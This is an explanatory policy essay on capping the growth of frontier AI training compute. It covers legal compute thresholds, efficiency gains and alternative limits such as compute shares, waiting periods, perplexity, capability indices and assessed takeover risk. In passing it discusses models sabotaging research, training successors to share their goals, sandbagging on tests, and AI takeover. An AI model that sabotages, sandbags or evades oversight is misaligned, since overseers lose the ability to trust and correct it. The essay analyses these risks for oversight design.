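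Under Aguirre's rule, a company that had trained a model right at the growth limit couldn't distil it into a smaller one, because the smaller model's total would include all the compute from the larger run plus the small amount used for distillation. The larger run has already complied with the limit, so it makes little sense to count it against the company twice. The rule is more useful when the larger model belongs to someone outside the agreement, because without it a signatory could benefit from a run that it was not allowed to do itself.

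If a developer joins several separately trained models and trains them further as one, the Frontier Model Forum adds up all their compute. If the models only work side by side, as a chat model and a separate safety filter do, the Forum counts each one separately. Under a limit with this rule, a company could build a product out of many models that each comply, even if their combined training compute was far above the limit.

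### Failed and discarded runs

Developers try out many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and abandon some large runs. The Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't contain information from them. The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments, and Aguirre leaves out trials that a person has decided to discard.

The amounts of compute at stake are large, as the GPT-5 example showed. A company could also do five runs at the limit and keep the best one. As long as a person chose which run to keep, the company would report only that run, despite having used five times the permitted compute.

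The condition that humans do the learning may soon matter. The European Commission's exemption applies to compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and Aguirre's applies to discards "on the basis of human judgment". Both assume that researchers look at the results and decide what to try next. If an AI system runs the experiments and uses the results to design the next model, neither exemption clearly applies, and a large part of a company's research compute could count as training compute. This would fit the purpose of the 2026 pacing proposals, which are mainly about AI improving itself. But someone would have to decide, for each experiment, whether a person or an AI learned the lesson.

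### Changes to a finished model

Developers often keep training a model after its release. The European Commission treats all of a company's further work on a model, from the start of the large pretraining run onwards, as part of the same model, so the model's total compute keeps rising. A growth limit would need to specify which date's limit applies to that total. Suppose a company uses the full limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and adds 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning a year later, when the limit has doubled. The total of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would exceed the limit from the first day of the run but not the current one.

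Under a separate test in the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP example, the cutoff is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be this large today and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

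The two rules leave a gap. If one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another modifies it using 2.9 × 10²⁴ more, the result has taken 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither company has to notify anyone under these rules, because the first company's training stays below the 10²⁵ threshold and the second company's modification uses less than a third of the original compute. California's definition, as Orrick summarises it, counts the original run plus all later material modifications. That would suit a growth limit better, since a signatory could otherwise start from a non-signatory's published model and count only the compute it added.

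### What happens at the legal thresholds

None of these laws caps training compute. A developer that exceeds the threshold may carry on training, but it has additional duties.

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines require the company to estimate its compute before the large pretraining run starts and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold. The company then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. According to Legal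 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has been able to fine these companies since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but doing so takes time. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Tens of models were about to exceed the threshold, which lawmakers had set with 2023 technology in mind.

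The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Its purpose is transparency, and the legislature didn't assume that everything below the threshold was safe. The law's findings state that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the original Act, a model had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as closely tracking California's law. The amended Act still uses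 the compute threshold to define a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Act now uses revenue instead of compute to decide which developers are large enough to have the additional duties.

The 10²⁶ figure already appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models above that level to the federal government. The order is no longer in force.

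This use of thresholds fits *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which recommends using them to find models that may need oversight and then deciding on safety measures after a closer look. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but it doesn't have to be a very good one for this purpose. If the count is too high, a company has some unnecessary paperwork and can contest the result. Under a growth limit, a count that is too high could stop a training run, and one that is too low could let a company train a larger model than its rivals. Companies would therefore gain more from a low count and have more reason to argue over every exclusion.

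### Estimates from outside

People outside a company can only estimate its compute, and for most leading models they lack the data they need to do so. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, notes that papers and other sources often don't report compute straightforwardly. Epoch AI therefore estimates it and records how confident it is in each estimate. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, adds that complex model designs make compute harder to count and that the counting methods still need standardising.

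Small uncertainties about a training run can multiply into a large uncertainty about its total compute. Suppose a journalist learns that a company trained a model on 10,000 to 20,000 H100s for 30 to 60 days. The chips may have run at 30% to 50% utilisation, in either 16-bit or 8-bit format. The total could then be anywhere from about 7.7 × 10²⁴ to about 10²⁶ FLOP, a 13-fold range. The model could be below the EU's threshold or just above California's. If a limit let compute double each year, that range would cover more than three and a half years of permitted growth.

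For the closed frontier models of 2026, there is little to go on beyond the unofficial estimate for what is probably Mythos 5.

The European Commission may know more than the public, because companies that notify it have to state their compute to two significant figures and explain how they estimated it. But the Commission has to protect their trade secrets, so rivals and the public don't automatically see the numbers. *FLOP around and find out*, a forum post on measuring training runs, points out that the thresholds in both the EU and California depend entirely on what developers report about themselves.

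## What a limit on training compute leaves free to grow

A developer that keeps to a growth limit can still build better models by finding better methods. Researchers measure the combined effect of compute and methods as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown defined it in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods need a third of the compute last year's methods needed for the same result, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to last year.

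Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. Suppose efficiency improves 3× a year. If training compute grows 5× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. Limiting training compute growth to 2× a year reduces that to 6×.

The limit slows the growth of effective compute from about 15-fold to 6-fold a year. Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time compute grows tenfold, so it is fairer to compare the logarithms of these rates than the rates themselves. On that scale, the limit slows growth by about a third (log 6 is 66% of log 15). A hundredfold gain takes about 2.6 years instead of 1.7.

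| Efficiency gain per year | Effective growth at 5× compute | Effective growth at 2× compute | Slowdown on a log scale | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5× | 2× | 57% | 2.9 → 6.6 |
| 3× | 15× | 6× | 34% | 1.7 → 2.6 |
| 6× | 30× | 12× | 27% | 1.4 → 1.9 |
| 10× | 50× | 20× | 23% | 1.2 → 1.5 |
| 16× | 80× | 32× | 21% | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| 60× | 300× | 120× | 16% | 0.8 → 1.0 |

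In every row the limit removes the same factor of 2.5 a year. The faster methods improve, the less that factor matters.

### How fast methods are improving

Ho and other researchers published the 3× figure in a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar numbers. Gundlach and colleagues found about 3× a year among openly available models, after accounting for cheaper hardware, and Amodei guessed about 4× in 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Amodei's number is a guess and the 2024 study leaves out everything after pretraining.

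Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about 6× a year. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks (standardised tests). To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they used families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes, so that any difference within a family came from compute. They attributed any improvement that compute couldn't explain to better methods.

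Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Two imply gains of 4× and 5× a year. The third implies 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why. Their full range runs from 1× (no gain) to 50×.

In the same analysis, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods account for about 0.3 of those units, so developers would keep more than half of the progress even if they froze training compute completely, though the estimate for a complete freeze could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Assuming the average relationship between compute and capability for LLaMA models, limiting compute growth to 2× a year would leave about 0.41 units, a slowdown of about a quarter.

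Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a co-author of its draft treaty, got much higher figures in a forum post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which he warned might contain major mistakes. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across the scores was 16× a year. A weighted average came to about 60×, but Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave none to the four highest scores.

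Results for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 6× estimate, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first suspected that two inefficient models had caused the high figures, but withdrew the claim after Scher removed them and still got 16× and 44×. He also pointed out that newer models may score well because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because they use more compute on each answer. But Shah agreed that 3× was too low for what Scher was measuring, and his own forecast for one score implied a 13-fold fall within a year.

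Scher measured catch-up, which is how much less compute it takes to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers can copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs, so they may improve faster than the leaders. The 16× and 60× rows of the table therefore probably understate how much a limit would slow the frontier. They matter more for a fixed ceiling. If catch-up continued at 16× a year, then in three years it would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, well under the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴.

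Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post giving only its author's views, has a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Across that range, a limit of 2× a year would slow effective growth by between 17% and 40%. The one-third slowdown in the central example is therefore towards the optimistic end.

### Whether better methods need more compute

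All of this assumes that methods improve at the same rate with or without a limit. They might improve faster with one, because a cap on the final run doesn't restrict experiments, and a company that can't use its chips for a larger run may use them to test more ideas. To cancel a 2× limit, efficiency would have to grow by 7.5× a year instead of 3×.

Freed chips alone probably wouldn't achieve that. Suppose the final run would have taken a fifth of a company's research compute, and the company spends it on experiments instead. Its experiments then get 25% more compute. If it takes four times the compute to double the pace of research, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, efficiency would grow by about 3.4× a year instead of 3×. A company could raise that rate further by also moving chips from serving customers to research. An agreement would have to cover all research compute to prevent this.

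Methods might also improve more slowly under a limit, because some increase efficiency mainly in large runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to such methods. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of over 20,000×, nearly all of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The other innovations MIT FutureTech tested added less than 10× in total.

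If this is right, a developer that can't scale up also loses part of the gain from its best ideas. If efficiency growth fell from 3× to 2× a year as a result, effective compute would grow by only 4× a year, and the limit would slow its growth by half instead of a third. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the larger figure depends on extrapolating across a factor of 100,000 in compute.

Epoch AI also notes that models have recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers now filter their data heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay specialist firms for more. One of these firms, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A limit on FLOP doesn't restrict what a company spends on data.

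A cap on the final training run would slow methods that need scale, but would do little to slow gains from better data or from ideas that researchers can test on small models. How much the cap would slow progress overall depends on which of these matters more at the frontier, and there is little public evidence on that.

### Inference, reinforcement learning and distillation

A company can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of five. If it makes ten independent attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises from 20% to 89%. The compute counted as training stays the same because the model isn't trained any further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this technique, step-by-step reasoning and document retrieval among the ways to change a model's risks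 that current thresholds don't capture.

*Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that enhancements after pretraining, including these techniques and further training, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If permitted training compute doubles each year, that equals 2.3 to 4.3 years of growth. But the company has to pay for extra inference every time it uses the model. It may not be able to afford this for every customer, but it could for a few valuable tasks, such as its own AI research. This is a problem for an agreement whose supporters worry mainly about AI improving itself.

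Reinforcement learning is easier to bring under a limit, provided the agreement counts it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pretraining, because later training took little compute at the time. If an agreement followed that advice today, a company could do a pretraining run at the limit and then use the same amount of compute again for reinforcement learning. If the limit doubled each year, the company's total training compute would be a year ahead of it.

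Progress seems to have sped up around the time developers adopted this kind of training. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, and every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. This is weak evidence because the change began some months before the first reasoning models came out. The researchers also found an acceleration 38% of the time when they tested their method on simulated data that had none.

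A company could also get around a limit that counts reinforcement learning by paying an outside firm to generate the attempts, score them and send back the best ones. AI Futures Project, which raised this problem for its own pacing proposals, proposes that companies agree not to buy any AI-generated data from outside.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's language model BERT with about 3% of the compute. If the original model complied with the limit, a copy that nearly matches it doesn't advance the frontier. But the copy needs less compute to run, so a company with a fixed number of chips can have it make many more attempts at each problem. Distillation can also work in the agreement's favour. AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models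 to distil from.

### From a filter to a cap

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued from gaps like these that existing compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years.

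These comparisons are weaker than they look, because a smaller model doesn't always take less compute to train. But Hooker also has an objection that doesn't depend on them. Researchers can predict fairly well how compute affects a model's ability to predict text, but not which practical abilities will appear at what scale. She argues that nobody has given a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number. She would instead examine the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on several measures, including compute.

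Heim and Koessler concede much of this. In their account, compute correlates with better text prediction, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They defend compute only as a first filter before closer tests. A developer can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and a developer using given methods can't reduce it without getting a worse model.

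Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argued for keeping the thresholds, on the grounds that the frontier models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. GPT-5 has since weakened that argument.

The defence is harder to apply to a cap. Heim and Koessler hold that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final its consequences should be. Notifying a regulator is mild, but a cap stops the run before there is a model to test. By their standard, training compute is a poor basis for deciding to stop a run.

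Hooker's complaint about arbitrary numbers has less force against a growth limit, because the case for one depends only on more compute generally bringing faster progress, not on danger beginning at a particular number of FLOP. A growth limit also only delays the harmless runs it blocks. If the limit doubles every year, a company that wants to do a run at twice the permitted size has to wait a year. Heim and Koessler are more willing to accept firm requirements where the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies meet it, as would be the case with a limit at the frontier.

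When a compute threshold is used as a filter, regulators can still step in if a model below it turns out to be dangerous, as the European Commission can by designating the model. A pure compute limit provides no comparable remedy, because a company that stays below the limit has done everything it promised, even if its model is dangerous. The limit can slow the industry down on average, but companies would still need another way to decide whether a particular model is safe.

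They also can't fix this by lowering the limit to offset better methods. If efficiency grows by somewhere between 2× and 50× a year, the limit that keeps effective compute constant could be anywhere from half to a fiftieth of the previous year's.

### Compute overhang

In OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman also gave an argument for building AGI sooner, writing that shorter timelines seemed easier to coordinate and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". The reasoning is that if the first human-level AI needs nearly all the computing power its developer can get, the developer can't quickly train a much larger model or run huge numbers of copies. If the same AI arrived years later, when chips were cheap and plentiful, the developer could quickly do both.

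This fits badly with the growth limit in the same statement. If developers hold back their training runs while factories keep producing chips, they create the overhang that Altman wanted to avoid.

A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion to produce more AI chips. Critics replied that nobody who feared an overhang would try to multiply the world's supply of chips. Altman's argument concerns how much further a developer can scale once AGI exists, and more factories would increase that, even if chips in constant use don't count as an overhang. The criticism shows that his plans were inconsistent, but his argument could still be right.

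The size of an overhang depends on how many chips developers buy during the limit. If a company's largest run grows by 2× a year and its capacity grows by 2.5×, the current growth rate of AI chip sales, the gap after three years is only about twofold. If capacity grows by 5× a year, the gap is about 16-fold. In the meantime, the chips would serve customers or run experiments, and the company would have to give up some of that work to start a larger run.

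Suppose the limit lapses after two years and a company has enough chips to return at once to the old trend of 5× a year. Its next run could be 6.25 times larger than the limit allowed. With efficiency also growing by 3× a year, that jump equals about eight months of progress at the old pace. The company would end up roughly where it would have been without the limit. Researchers would have had more time to study weaker models, but those eight months of progress would arrive in a single training run.

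Companies can save up more than chips. AI Futures Project warns that they might generate data during a pause on training and keep it for later. They could also store scored attempts for reinforcement learning and collect methods that looked promising in small experiments. If MIT FutureTech is right about how methods depend on scale, some of these would work much better in the first large run than in the small experiments, and capabilities would jump by more than one would expect from the number of chips.

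The companies could spread this out by ending the limit gradually. In the same example, they could let the limit rise by 10× a year until it caught up with the trend of 5× a year, which would take about 2.6 years. They would have to agree on this at the start, because an agreement that ends in a dispute between its members is unlikely to end gradually.

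## Other quantities a limit could be set on

Many of these gaps arise because the limit applies only to the size of a training run. In 2026 researchers and executives proposed limiting other things: how a company divides its compute, how soon a new model may help with research, how well it predicts text, how high it scores on tests, and how much risk its developer is taking. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, developed several of these proposals in the most detail. It wrote them for the US government to enforce, but thinks some might need only coordination between companies.

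### Shares of compute

In August, AI Futures Project suggested that each frontier company use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including the AI systems that help with the research. Auditors working inside each company would check these percentages.

Experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and synthetic data would all have to fit within the same 5%, so nobody would need to assign them to particular models. Auditors would instead have to decide what each workload was for.

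A company could disguise research as customer service by training on its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would therefore ban such training. It would also ban buying AI-generated data.

Safety research is harder to separate from capabilities research, because many projects advance both. The proposal gets around this by requiring the company to publish the code and results of everything it does with the safety share. If the company used that compute to improve its models, it would bear the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals.

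The drawback is that companies won't want to run safety experiments on their production code if they have to publish it, and experiments on other code may be less relevant. AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5%, and allow approved exceptions for code that reveals a model's design. It would raise the share to 25% only once the published work was advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much. When it modelled the full proposal, it assumed the safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

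In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean developed the idea into a cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

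Cutting research's share of a company's compute from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a relationship between compute and research under which this would roughly halve the pace of research. But the cap doesn't limit the company's total compute, so after this one-time cut, research compute can grow as fast as before. If the company's capacity grew by 2.5× a year, research compute would return to its original level after about 19 months.

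AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. The 70% minimum would also be hardest on companies with few customers, which would have to cut their prices or leave chips idle.

### Waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it substantially. AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months.

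A limit could also be set on how much AI contributes to its own development, which training compute doesn't measure. Some evidence suggests that this contribution is already large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining research at Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that capabilities there have recently advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

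A wait of fourteen days per generation of models may not make much difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days.

Even 84 days overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait. Suppose each new model lets them work twice as fast as the last. In 14 days with the old model, they get as much done as they would in seven with the new one, so each wait sets them back seven days, or 42 days over six generations. If each new model makes them only 20% faster, each wait sets them back less than two and a half days. A 90-day wait would set them back 45 days per generation in the first case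 and 15 in the second.

A waiting period before a company can use a new model for its own AI research slows the company most when AI speeds up research most. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen should expect the rule to slow companies very little. Under a nine-month wait, a company that trained a new frontier model every three months would always be doing its research with a model three generations old. Customers would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them for this work. The wait would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

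Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

The length of a 14-day wait is easy to check, but a company has some freedom in deciding when the wait starts. For example, it could save a copy of the model three weeks before training ends and treat that copy as a separate model that has already waited. It can also argue that a model doesn't advance the frontier. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that the company decides where that work ends and capabilities research begins. AI Futures Project would ideally make similar exceptions, but would drop them if they made the rule too complex or too easy to get around. Without the exceptions, safety researchers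 would also have to work without the newest models.

A freeze, a variation on the waiting period, bans the use of any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps on research compute to be about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine the two approaches, because caps slow research immediately and the other rules have longer-term benefits. They hold this view tentatively and would support whichever policy turned out to be much more feasible.

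### Perplexity

To illustrate OpenAI's proposed measure, suppose a model reads a passage and assigns probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 40% to the four tokens that actually come next. The product of these probabilities is 0.04, or one in 25. The fourth root of 25 is about 2.24, which is the model's perplexity on those tokens. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of 2.24 is about 0.8, the log perplexity. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a log perplexity of 0.

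The differences between OpenAI's models look small on this scale. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4's 0.91 means about 40%. OpenAI reports that a later model, which scored about 0.76 (47%), began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. The company expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

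Developers could go beyond the agreed score once they reached a safety milestone. OpenAI's example is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit, so the pace would depend on safety research rather than a fixed yearly rate.

A perplexity limit accounts for improvements in pretraining methods and data, which a compute limit does not restrict. That is partly why Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric for setting limits. thezvi collected both responses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Developers can also predict perplexity fairly well before a large run, which is harder with most measures of capability, so they could plan the run to stay within the limit.

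The largest gap in a limit on perplexity is that it doesn't cover improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. In its data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's score, they could still have built something like GPT-5.2.

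Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 100-byte passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 20 nats. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens, its log perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 20 longer tokens, its log perplexity is 1.0, which looks much worse. Dividing the loss by the passage's length in bytes instead gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte.

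Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested using bits per byte for comparisons between companies. He also published a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

That data is a snapshot of OpenAI's internal code, which the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. It is reasonable for tracking OpenAI's own progress, but a shared standard would need data that doesn't favour one company's programming habits. OpenAI's series also may not be fully consistent. thezvi notes a concern that it doesn't correct for a change of tokeniser after GPT-4, and reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape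 of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

Another problem with limiting the score is that its minimum is unknown. Some text can't be predicted with certainty, so no model can reach zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. OpenAI expects small improvements near the minimum to bring larger gains in intelligence, so equal steps in the score would become more dangerous over time.

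*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to risk and can't show what an AI agent will do once it has access to other software. O'Shei would instead test whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

Under a limit, developers would also have a reason to make their scores worse. If the shared test used computer code, a developer could leave much of the code out of its pretraining data and teach the model to program during reinforcement learning. An agreement would need several secret test sets and a rule about when in training to measure the scores.

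### Capability indices

A limit on a capability index would also cover the later stages of training. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, much as Ho and colleagues did in their study of algorithmic progress. Developers could agree to let the best score rise by no more than a fixed number of points a year. This would be a numerical version of the capability limit that OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023.

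AI Futures Project would mainly use such an index to check whether its compute shares were working and to adjust them. An index score can also determine when an obligation takes effect. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies spend a quarter of their compute on safety by the time their models reach that score. The 25% figure is based on nuclear plants, where safety often makes up at least 20–30% of capital costs.

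The 205-point figure depends on a much weaker comparison. The post puts the damage from the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and the damage from arguably the most harmful AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, a difference of roughly 150 times, or just over seven doublings. It adds five ECI points for each doubling of danger to GPT-6 Astra's score of 169, which gives about 205. The author chose five points because that increase used to go with a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The author acknowledges that treating this as a doubling of danger is inaccurate.

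Even with the time horizon, equal proportional increases don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that let the horizon double each year could permit a small improvement one year and a large one the next.

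Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the METR trend implies, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, a limit based on benchmarks could stop companies too early. His evidence is a good reason to include real work in the index, although a company's internal work is harder for outsiders to test.

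The tests also go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An index used in an agreement would need a steady supply of harder tasks, and signatories might suspect that each new task favours a rival.

An agreement would also have to cover unreleased models, because a limit based on public models' scores would let a company keep a much stronger model for its own research. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic depends partly on internal models. thezvi points out that the public models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate.

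If the limit were set on an index of test scores, companies could game it by training models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by having other AI systems check the company's work for signs of such training. It also proposes keeping some benchmarks private. A company could also exceed the limit by accident, because nobody can calculate a model's score before training it. The agreement would have to specify whether the company could use such a model for anything.

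### Assessed risk

The most direct approach is to limit the risk itself. AI Futures Project proposes that several outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a maximum. The group's example is about 1% a month.

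The calculation assumes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the example, racing through this period carries a 75% chance of takeover, which the United States could reduce to about 40% with risk limits while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies for 18 months, a 40% total risk comes to a little under 1% per company per month.

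However, the limits are meant to lengthen this period. If it lasted 30 months, the same 40% would allow each company less than 0.6% a month. AI Futures Project also expects less risk early on, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average. It accepts that even 1% is extremely high, and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Per hour, 1% a month is about 14,000 times higher.

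A risk limit would reward precautions that don't count under a compute or capability limit. A company could lower its assessed risk, and so keep developing at the same pace, by using a less efficient but safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that it had caught misbehaving.

Nobody can count risk the way they count FLOP. If one assessor estimates 0.2% and another 5%, an equal weighting gives 2.6%, and the company's future depends largely on who chose the assessors. Their accuracy is also difficult to check, because the event they are predicting would happen at most once. Such judgements are uncertain even when assessors have unusually good access, as METR did at Anthropic. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

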